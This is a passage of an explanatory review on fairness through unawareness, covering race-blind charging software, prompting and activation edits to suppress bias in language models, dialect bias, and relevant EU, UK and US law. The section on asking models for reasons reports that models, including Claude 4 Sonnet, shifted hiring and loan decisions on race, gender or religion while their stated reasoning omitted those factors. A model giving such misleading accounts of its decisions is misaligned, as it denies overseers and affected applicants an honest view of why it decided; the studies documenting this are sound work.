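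In the 2019–20 pilot, prosecutors recommended charges in 68 per cent of cases after reading the redacted report but brought them in 57 per cent after the second review. They changed their minds in 144 of 416 cases, about a third. The second review also included new evidence, such as photographs and video, so these changes don't show that race influenced them.

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated the current software, bc2, which they helped develop. Prosecutors used bc2, which runs on the language model GPT-4.1, in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states. In the 1,067 they used to test the redactions, bc2 missed at least one name, mention of race or description of skin colour in 3.3 per cent of narratives. These are the three kinds of information California requires prosecutors to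 remove.

bc2 also removes locations and more physical details, such as hairstyles. Counting those, it missed something in 6.7 per cent of narratives. An earlier version had failed in 30.0 per cent, partly because it overlooked police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The current figure may be slightly too low, since the researchers used the same reports to find the errors and to measure the improvement. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7 per cent of documents, but they could report only the mistakes they noticed.

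Complete redaction doesn't prevent a reader from guessing race. Walia and colleagues asked a language model to score each narrative for many possible clues to the arrested person's race, from names and neighbourhoods to clothing, pets and ways of speaking. They then trained logistic regressions to predict whether the person was non-white, and left out the scores for whatever a given set of rules would remove. They calculated AUC within each county, because a prosecutor already knows which county a case comes from:

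| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redactions California requires | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's broader redactions | 0.627 |
| Baseline, mainly the alleged offence and the county's population | 0.529 |

The state's required redactions remove about 41 per cent of the difference between the full narrative and the baseline, and bc2's remove about 66 per cent. That means bc2 eliminates 43 per cent of the signal that remains after the required redactions. These figures are based on the assumption that the software finds everything it is supposed to remove, so they test the rules more than the software. They also depend on how well one language model detects clues.

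As a check, Walia and colleagues tried a different probe that used embeddings of the full, unredacted narratives, and it reached an AUC of only 0.673. That is lower than the other method's score after the state's redactions, so an auditor with only the embedding probe could have concluded that the original reports were already fairly safe. The researchers think 1,445 narratives were too few for the embedding probe to learn from.

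Some clues to race probably have to stay. A victim's words may be in African American English, and rewriting them could change the evidence. The alleged crime can also correlate with race. Walia and colleagues add that in a county where most arrests involve one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor might assume that every anonymous suspect belongs to it.

It is still unclear whether redaction changes who gets charged. In the 2019–20 pilot, prosecutors brought charges in 57 per cent of the cases with a race-blind review and 52 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between the cases, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with the review (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). The researchers had found little sign of racial bias in that office's earlier charging decisions, so redaction may have had little to correct.

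A randomised trial should give a better answer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered it in *Blind Justice* and planned for 49,000 cases at five sites, with race-blind review in 34,380 of them. The main outcome is whether the review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. They calculated that they would have an 81 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the original difference was 2.75 percentage points and redaction removed nine-tenths of it. They could easily miss a smaller effect. The trial had finished by September 2026, but Walia and colleagues didn't report its results.

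Poggio (2025), in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*, reported that prosecutors spent about 20 per cent longer on cases that went through the university-built software, though the evidence was anecdotal. San Francisco's district attorney said the office couldn't start race-blind charging without another $1.4 million for software and about seven more staff.

### Checking blindness requires data on the attribute

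A bank can show that its model doesn't receive race by producing the list of input columns, and nobody has to know any customer's race. With text, someone usually has to record people's race to show that a system is blind to it. An auditor can swap identity terms without knowing who wrote a comment, but needs to know people's groups to train a probe, use INLP or LEACE, or compare error rates.

According to the Commission on State Mandates, California's law requires counties to collect anonymous data on suspects' race in cases where the charging decision changed between the first, race-blind review and the second, or where the race-blind process failed. Collecting the data doesn't make the first review less blind, as long as the prosecutor doing it can't see them. A company could similarly give data on race to an auditor and keep them from the people who build or run the classifier.

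Datasets often lack sensitive attributes. Wang and Singh (2023) note in *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media* that Facebook requires new users to give their gender and date of birth, while LinkedIn requires neither. They argue that researchers need sensitive attributes to measure bias and can infer them when they are missing. In two studies of Twitter users who had agreed to link their accounts to survey answers, a standard correction reduced bias even when the researchers inferred the attribute.

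Wang and Singh concentrated on gender because software can infer it accurately. Race is harder to infer. A common method uses surnames and addresses, which can misclassify women who take the name of a husband from another ethnic group. If an auditor can infer gender from people's posts accurately enough to run the test, a classifier that reads the same posts can probably infer it too, even if it isn't given gender as an input.

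Even Iskander and colleagues, whose method needs no group labels for training, strongly recommend collecting a small set of labelled texts to check the result. But a very small set is not enough to detect weak leaks. With 100 test texts divided equally between two groups, a probe must be right about 60 per cent of the time for the auditor to confidently distinguish it from random guessing. With 400 texts, 55 per cent is enough.

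## Applying the standard to language models that classify by prompt

Editing the training data only works for a developer who trains the classifier, and many organisations now skip training. An employer can send a general-purpose language model a résumé with an instruction such as "Decide whether to interview this candidate and answer yes or no". The employer has no training examples to edit and, if another company sells access to the model, usually can't see or change the numbers inside it either.

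The employer can still redact the résumé or instruct the model to ignore protected attributes. If the model's weights are public, the employer can also alter its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. An instruction is the easiest option, but it fits the definition of unawareness worst, because the model still receives the attribute and the employer has to trust that the attribute doesn't affect the result.

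### Telling the model to ignore the attribute

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of such instructions on Claude 2.0, which Anthropic has long since replaced. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about whether to give someone something, such as a visa, a mortgage or a job offer, where "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts.

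Each group's score was its log odds of a "yes" minus those for a 60-year-old white man. If he had a 50 per cent chance of a "yes", a score of 1 would give the other group a 73 per cent chance. Without special instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and the non-white groups, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and gender were smaller when only a name indicated them.

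The researchers then added instructions to the end of the prompts. One of the most effective told the model that the full profile was there only because of a "technical quirk" and that using protected characteristics was illegal, and asked it to imagine a redacted profile and decide as it would for that. The average score fell to about 0.15, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 54 per cent. The new answers had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model was still distinguishing between profiles. But the old answers were biased, so they are an imperfect benchmark. A more informative test would be to delete the attributes and check whether the model gives the same answers as when told to imagine them gone.

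Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions like these can fail in longer, more realistic prompts. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They then tested four instructions against bias, including one from Tamkin and colleagues. With each of the four, the gaps between groups were close to zero in short prompts.

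Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture taken from Meta's careers page. With the same four instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash now recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. For Mistral Small 24B, a smaller model with public weights, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

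Language about diversity on Meta's page might have explained the result, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted it. The gap disappeared when the prompt asked the three commercial models for a short explanation before the answer, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. So an employer who tests an instruction in one prompt can't assume it will work in another. Newer models have replaced all three commercial ones, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions, so the size of the gap in a current hiring system could be quite different.

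### Redacting the text

Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names. They added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to suggest a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory to suggest a white one. The open models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. Colleges differ in prestige and specialities as well as in who attends them, so this test alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race.

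The Singapore résumés that Tan and colleagues used had no names either. To measure what each type of cue revealed, the researchers removed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies one type at a time and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. With languages alone, its F1 score for ethnicity was at least 0.97, and with none of the cues it was 0.13. For gender, the score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added and 0.98 with all four types of cue. Human volunteers who saw all the cues did about as well.

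Tan and colleagues then had 18 models score each résumé from 1 to 100. Each job had 41 versions of a résumé with the same qualifications, so all 41 should have tied for the top score. But the average demographic group had a top-scoring résumé for only about 30 per cent of the jobs. The most and least successful groups differed by about 6 percentage points on average, much less than the shortfall that all the groups shared. The models therefore seem to have been very sensitive to irrelevant details in general, with a smaller bias between groups as well.

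Chinese men most often ranked highest and Malay women lowest. In a second test, the models compared each résumé with a version without the cues. Chinese men again did best, and Indian candidates did worst. Some of the cues could be relevant to a job, since a robotics club might suggest technical skill. But none of the jobs required a particular language, and when the researchers changed only the stated languages, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tried.

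In this experiment, deleting the whole section on languages and interests would have solved the problem, because the versions were otherwise identical. Real résumés also contain cues in the work history and the wording. If a language model writes the résumé, redacting it afterwards may not remove these cues. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* attached different names to the same anonymised profiles from a job-matching company and had ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen models write the German résumés from them. The wording varied with the gender that the name suggested.

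### Changing the model's activations

For the four models with public weights, Karvonen and Marks also tried a relative of the linear erasure methods described earlier. They took prompts from Tamkin and colleagues' study and averaged the model's activations separately for Black and white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. The edit for one direction is

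v′ = v − (u·v − b)u,

where v is the list of activations for a token, u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If those averages are 4 and 2, the edit sets every token's position along the direction to 3. The researchers chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero, as INLP does, left one family of models unable to give valid answers. They applied the edit to every token in every layer, which should make it harder for later layers to reconstruct what an earlier edit removed.

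The edit usually reduced the gap between groups to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked for the college cues, even though the directions came from prompts unrelated to those colleges. This is the best evidence that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' prestige.

The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a general knowledge test, and the last two columns give the share of candidates recommended for interview in the realistic prompts:

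| Model | Change in MMLU score | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 points | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 points | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 points | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 points | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. The largest gap they report for any prompt is 15 points, and raising the less favoured group to the other group's rate would raise the average by only 7.5 points. The average rose by 13.5, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient with the group it already favoured. An employer using the edited model would have to check how many people it accepts, as well as whether it treats groups equally.

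### Dialect without identity terms

An employer can redact an applicant's name, but the applicant's dialect still shows throughout their writing. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that linguists use to study prejudice, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Instead of playing recordings to people, the researchers gave language models 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They also ran the tests on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things.

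The researchers put the texts into prompts such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and compared how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race, and replacing identity terms with a token would leave "I be so happy" unchanged.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The five adjectives that the first three models linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". White American students had also chosen these three words to describe Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951. But when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the strongest associations were all positive, so a test that used only identity terms would have made these two models look unprejudiced.

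The researchers then asked for three kinds of decision:

- For jobs, the models had to match people to occupations. They linked African American English less strongly to occupations overall, and especially to prestigious ones. The occupations with the weakest links included professor, psychologist and economist, while those with the strongest included cook, soldier and guard.
- In a hypothetical trial for an unspecified crime, the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models chose conviction 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English.
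- In a second trial, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between life in prison and death. The models chose death 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

The conviction result held for every model the researchers could test, and the death penalty result held for every model except T5. These trials are artificial, since a tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of whether someone committed a crime. A model with real evidence might give the dialect less weight. The researchers also tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard spelling could account for the results.

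Larger models processed African American English better but had stronger negative associations with it. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, improved GPT-3.5's statements about African Americans but had no clear effect on its associations with the dialect. Newer models have since replaced all 12 versions tested.

Later models show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* covers 19 models available in early 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both dialects. The table shows how much more or less often they answered "yes" for the version in African American English:

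| Question | Average difference | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

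The question about tone is partly about writing style, so a large difference there is less surprising. A difference in how intelligent the writer seems is harder to excuse when both versions have the same meaning. The study's author wrote all 35 texts to include typical features of the dialect, so with such a small and constructed sample, the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary writing. Several of these models also have newer versions now.

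The same models that penalized dialect favored minority-associated names when judging who was hireable, by an average of 3 points for Black-associated names. The study suggests that developers trained their models to avoid bias against names, which is easy to test for, and overcorrected. That would also explain why the much larger penalty for dialect remains, though the study didn't examine how any model was trained.

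The dialect penalty can grow when a model compares two people. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each tweet in Hofmann and colleagues' 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

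When DeepSeek-V3 rated the tweets separately, d was above 0.5 for 8 of the 12 traits. When it rated both versions side by side, d was above 0.5 for 11, and the average d was 52 per cent higher. The gaps for the other two models also grew for most traits, although other versions of Llama showed smaller effects. Employers often want a ranking when hiring, so a check that scores one application at a time could miss part of the problem.

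Telling the models to be fair reduced the bias in most cases, but the effect varied with the wording and between runs. Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets separately, this reduced d for about half the traits and increased it for others. The effects on side-by-side ratings were inconsistent.

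These differences may not all be responses to race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models with adjectives relevant to renting a home. The models linked both African American English and a Nigerian vernacular to more negative adjectives than they did standard American English. But they sometimes reversed the pattern for standard Nigerian English, which has the same national and racial associations as the vernacular but much more prestige. The models may therefore be responding partly to a dialect's social status. Someone checking for unawareness of race has to distinguish this from a response to race, though the distinction may not matter to an applicant who loses a flat because of it.

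Sharma proposes altering texts that reveal too much, which could include rewriting them in standard English to redact the dialect. But Sharma notes that researchers have done little to check whether such rewriting preserves the meaning. For example, "he be late", which means that he is often late, could be mistranslated as "he is late", which means that he is late now.

### Asking the model for its reasons

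A language model can explain its answers, which a classifier built on BERT can't. If it rejects an applicant and writes that the applicant is too old, the employer has good evidence that it used age. But an explanation that never mentions age doesn't show that the model ignored it.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for keywords in the cases where the models had favoured one race or gender, and had GPT-4o review them. Neither check found any mention of race or gender as a factor. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, had changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. Again, none of the reasoning acknowledged the candidate's demographic group. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her military skills would transfer to a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly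 because his experience was mostly military.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically for factors that models use but do not give as reasons. A language model read a sample of applications and suggested factors that might matter, such as religion or fluency in Spanish. It then produced two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers counted a factor as hidden if it changed the decisions significantly but appeared as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

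The tests covered hiring, loans and university admissions, and used seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of these models now have successors. In the hiring test, which used 1,336 résumés, the hidden effects of gender and race all favoured women or Black applicants, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. In the loan test, which used 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one case, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one version of the application and as acceptable in the other.

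These effects are small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero for about a third of the hidden factors. The models also mentioned gender or race in many other cases, so their explanations sometimes reveal the use of a protected attribute. But Arcuschin and colleagues counted a statement that an attribute was "not a factor" as a mention. An auditor who searches explanations for words such as "gender" therefore also has to read what the model wrote about the attribute.

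Requiring an explanation doesn't reliably make decisions fairer either. When Tan and colleagues asked their 18 models for two or three sentences of reasoning before each score, the average gap between the most and least successful groups rose from 6.3 to 7.2 percentage points. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant tendency in either direction. An employer who wants to know whether a model uses an attribute will learn more from changing the attribute and comparing the answers, as both studies of hidden reasons did.

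## Judging whether unawareness is the right standard

A classifier could pass every test for blindness and still be unfair. The usual illustration is Kusner and colleagues' red car example, in which an insurer overcharges one racial group because it ignores race.

### The red car

In the example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. The insurer knows the colour of each car but not how aggressive its driver is.

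Let A be 1 for drivers in that group and −1 for the others, with equal numbers of each. Let U be a driver's aggressiveness, which averages 0 in both groups and has variance 1. The preference for red cars is X = A + U, and the accident risk is Y = U.

An insurer that follows fairness through unawareness predicts Y from X alone. The best weight for X is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, which is 1/2, so the prediction is

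0.5X = 0.5A + 0.5U.

The predicted risk averages 0.5 in the first group and −0.5 in the second, although the true average risk is 0 in both. If the insurer charges £500 plus £100 for each unit of predicted risk, a driver of average aggressiveness pays £550 in the first racial group and £450 in the second.

If the insurer uses both X and A, the regression gives X a weight of 1 and A a weight of −1. The prediction is then X − A = U, and both drivers pay £500. The model uses race only to cancel the part of the preference for red cars that comes from race. It is also more accurate for both groups, since the average squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.

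Kusner and colleagues' own criterion, counterfactual fairness, requires a prediction to be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to a different group. The blind prediction fails this test, and the one that uses race passes.

### The same problem in a comment

Swearing can cause the same error in a toxicity filter. Let X be the amount of swearing in a comment, U its hostility, and A whether the author's group often swears without meaning any harm. African American English includes harmless swearing, as in "some random-ass bar", and Dorn and colleagues found that emotion classifiers often wrongly labeled such uses as anger. A filter that measures only swearing overestimates the hostility of comments from the group that often swears harmlessly by half a unit on average, and underestimates the other group's by the same amount.

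The effect on error rates can be large. Suppose that U follows a normal distribution, that a comment counts as hostile if U is above 1.5, and that the filter removes comments with a predicted score above 1. The filter wrongly removes about 10 per cent of the first group's harmless comments and none of the second group's. It catches all the hostile comments from the first group but only 2 per cent of those from the second. It applies the same rule to everyone and never receives anyone's race. (The difference in swearing is deliberately large here, so real gaps should be smaller.)

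Giving the filter the author's race would be a crude correction, because not everyone in a group writes alike. If a Black author who doesn't use the dialect posted a hostile comment, the filter would discount the swearing anyway. A better filter would recognise from the sentence itself that "random-ass" is harmless. But it needs some information about the dialect to do that, and concept erasure might remove that information.

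### When using the attribute makes things worse

Adding the attribute helped the insurer because the accident records were fair. If the labels are biased, it can do harm. The table extends the example to biased labels and shows the gap between the predictions for two people from different groups with the same U:

| What depends on the group | Gap without A | Gap with A |
|---|---|---|
| The feature only (X = A + U, Y = U) | 1 | 0 |
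| The labels only (X = U, Y = A + U) | 0 | 2 |
| Both (X = A + U, Y = A + U) | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, annotators might rate one group's comments as more hostile than they are, while the text contains no information about the author's group. Blindness then works perfectly, because the classifier cannot reproduce the annotators' prejudice. In the third row, the text indicates the group, so the blind classifier is as biased as the one that uses A.

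Kusner and colleagues give an example like the third row, in which discrimination affects both women's grades at university and their success afterwards. They show that adding gender to the regression no longer makes the prediction counterfactually fair. An insurer or a website therefore has to know where the bias comes from before it can tell whether unawareness will help, and it usually can't learn the source from the data alone.

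The third row is probably the most realistic for text, since dialect reveals the author's group and some annotators are biased against it. It may also be the most harmful. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added different kinds of bias to the training data of seven datasets and tested the resulting models on unbiased data. Having too few examples from a disadvantaged group did less harm than researchers commonly assume, while proxies combined with biased labels could do far more harm. None of the datasets consisted of text.

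### The case for unawareness

The main argument for unawareness is about how decisions are made. If an employer rejects a woman because she is Muslim, she has a complaint even if the employer hires Muslims and non-Muslims at the same rate. The employer could satisfy demographic parity by hiring a different Muslim, so parity doesn't address her complaint. Unawareness does, because it forbids rejecting her for her religion. Many people seem to share this view of fairness. In a survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, fewer people thought it fair to use race than any other feature.

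Outcome-based criteria also conflict with one another. Kusner and colleagues mention a well-known result that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a classifier that makes some mistakes generally can't have equal error rates and also make equally reliable predictions for both groups. Somebody has to choose between the two criteria. A developer who follows unawareness avoids that choice but has to decide which words count as protected.

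Unawareness is also closely related to the legal idea of disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on a protected attribute. According to Sharma, developers in regulated industries usually try to avoid disparate treatment by building models without protected attributes.

The narrowest version also has the advantage of needing no demographic records. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* lists reasons an organisation may lack them, including privacy law and applicants who withhold their gender for fear of discrimination. A website can replace identity terms with a token without knowing anything about its users, although it would need records to check the result with a probe.

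The loss of accuracy in the red car example is a weaker objection to unawareness when the classifier uses text. The insurer had only one feature besides race, so its predictions became much less accurate without race. A text has many features, and removing words reduced overall accuracy only slightly in the experiments on biographies and toxic comments, though it can matter for the few comments that depend on an identity term.

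### Equal results from a blind classifier

Some developers want a classifier that is blind to group membership but still gives equal results across groups, so they use methods that need group membership only during training. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) and argue that they combine the disadvantages of both approaches.

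Their main illustration is an employer that has always hired based on work experience, and the women who apply have less of it on average. Hair length has nothing to do with the job, but women tend to have longer hair. If an algorithm has to hire more women without using gender, it can give applicants credit for long hair. This helps men with long hair and harms women with short hair.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives an example that applies directly to résumés. To equalise admission rates between men and women, a classifier that is blind to gender can favour applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in fields with more men, such as machine learning.

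Some invented numbers show who gains and who loses. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply for a job, and that 60 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men studied human-computer interaction. The rest studied machine learning. The employer used to interview 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, whatever their field. To close the gap without interviewing more people overall, a blind classifier can raise the rate for human-computer interaction by 15 points and lower the rate for machine learning by 10:

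| Applicants | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|
| Women, human-computer interaction | 30% | 45% |
| Women, machine learning | 30% | 20% |
| Men, human-computer interaction | 40% | 55% |
| Men, machine learning | 40% | 30% |
| All women | 30% | 35% |
| All men | 40% | 35% |

The totals are now equal, but women in machine learning do worse than before and men in human-computer interaction do better than any other group. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* adds that such a system may worsen the injustice it is meant to correct. In this example, the system would discourage women from entering a field where they are already scarce.

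An employer that wants equal rates could instead use a lower threshold for women, which would help women in both fields. Lipton and colleagues prove that separate thresholds are the most accurate way to reach a given level of equality, and they prefer using the attribute openly over hiding its use in other features.

They also distinguish the technical property of not receiving group membership from the legal concept of disparate treatment, which depends partly on intent. An employer that rewarded an irrelevant feature to favour women might be guilty of disparate treatment even if its classifier never received anyone's gender.

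This criticism is about combining blindness with equal results, so someone who cares only about blindness can accept it. They would leave the interview rates at 30 and 40 per cent and say that the employer had applied the same rule to every applicant. Whether that is good enough depends on why the rates differ. If the women were interviewed less often because earlier managers undervalued their work, the rule would preserve those managers' prejudice.

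The criticism applies to some methods for text. Romanov and colleagues' training penalty, for example, uses people's names to equalise results between groups and produces a classifier that works without the names. The criticism doesn't apply to NLPGuard because it doesn't try to equalise results between groups.

### Tasks that need the attribute

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups. The US military draft, for instance, applies to men but not to women. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness research on language models has neglected such cases. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by treating all groups the same.

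They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and alike in the other half. One question asks which headwear a shop with a no-hats rule could forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap rather than a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious practice.

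The researchers score the models in two ways. Let A be the number of questions on which a model correctly distinguishes between groups. Let W be the number on which it distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike. Then

difference awareness = A / 1,000, and contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

A model that correctly distinguishes groups in 600 questions and wrongly does so in 200 scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. A model that never distinguishes groups scores 0 for difference awareness.

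The ten models tested in late 2024 are all old now. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely more than 0.75 on either new measure, difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Instructions to be unbiased nearly always reduced difference awareness. One of the four instructions tested was Tamkin and colleagues' instruction about a technical problem, which had worked well for decisions about loans and jobs. After such instructions, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might answer that neither sex was. When instructions encouraged models to notice differences, the models reported differences where there were none.

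Four of the benchmarks test facts, and the other four depend on value judgements that many people would dispute. One of these judgements is that a false accusation is more harmful when it matches a stereotype, so calling a Muslim a terrorist is worse than calling an atheist one. This matters for moderation, where a website often has to decide both whether to remove a comment and how urgently a person should review it. A filter that replaces "Muslim" and "atheist" with the same token can't distinguish between the two accusations.

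A defender of unawareness could reply that most of these questions are about groups, while the standard is for decisions about individuals. Greco and colleagues' "unless necessary" would also exempt many of the questions. That is a reasonable answer for a question about the draft, but people then have to decide which tasks qualify, and two supporters of unawareness may disagree about whether moderation does.

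### Whether the law will require it

Greco and colleagues give a practical reason for adopting the standard. They wrote in 2024 that upcoming laws would demand that "learning shall not be done on protected attributes", and cited European data protection law, the British government and US anti-discrimination law.

That prediction has not come true in any of the three places. Their own summary of the law doesn't support the prediction well either, since most of the summary describes limits on handling personal data and bans on discriminatory decisions. They also write that the United States passed a blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, but that was a White House document with no legal force. Using a classifier can violate anti-discrimination law even if the classifier didn't learn from a protected attribute, and a developer can sometimes lawfully train on one.

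### European Union law

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process "special categories" of personal data only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

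Article 9 covers information about identifiable people, so it doesn't match fairness through unawareness. It doesn't stop a filter from using the word "gay" in "Some people are gay", because that sentence reveals nobody's sexual orientation. The comment "As a gay man, I love this city" reveals its author's orientation, so a website needs a legal basis to process it even if the filter ignores the word "gay". Article 9 can also cover proxies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the name of someone's partner could be special-category data, because it can indirectly reveal sexual orientation.

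The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include software that employers use to filter job applications but not ordinary comment moderation. Article 10 sets rules for how developers of these systems collect and prepare data. Developers must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law doesn't explain how to do this.

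Checking for bias often needs the data that Article 9 restricts, so the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in late July, replaced that provision with a new Article 4a and extended the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. A website can now use this permission to test a toxicity filter, although the article doesn't require anyone to do so.

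The permission has strict conditions:

- The organisation can't do the job effectively with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls who has access.
- It doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them see the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
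- It records why it needed them.

The ban on sharing may be awkward for a company that wants an outside auditor to test its classifier, and the deletion rule could make it harder to repeat a probe after retraining. The conditions are strict partly because regulators wanted them to be. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards.

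The new regulation also delayed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A separate proposal would change the GDPR, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that it was still going through the legislative process.

EU equality law applies alongside both sets of rules, and it treats some proxies as direct discrimination.

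### The Equality Act in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids less favourable treatment "because of" a protected characteristic, whatever the motive. A classifier that marks down résumés containing the phrase "women's college" would probably break this rule. The Act does not specify which words a developer may use in training.

Most proxies, including "netball", fail the British courts' exact-match test for direct discrimination, so they come under the Act's separate rule on indirect discrimination. An employer whose classifier marks down "netball" could defend this by showing that using the word was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A correlation with past hiring decisions would be a poor defence if those decisions were biased.

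The Act sometimes requires an employer to take account of a characteristic. Employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and may treat them more favourably. The Act also restricts penalising someone for a consequence of a disability. Suppose a résumé explains a two-year employment gap by mentioning cancer, which counts as a disability under the Act. If software deletes the word "cancer" but leaves the gap, the classifier may mark the applicant down for being out of work, and the employer has removed the explanation it should have considered.

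### United States law

US law comes closest to unawareness in consumer credit. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* reports that lenders have to ensure fairness without collecting or using an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions, notably for mortgages. In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids decisions based on such attributes. Since 1991 it has also barred employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests, which seems to rule out the separate thresholds that Lipton and colleagues prefer.

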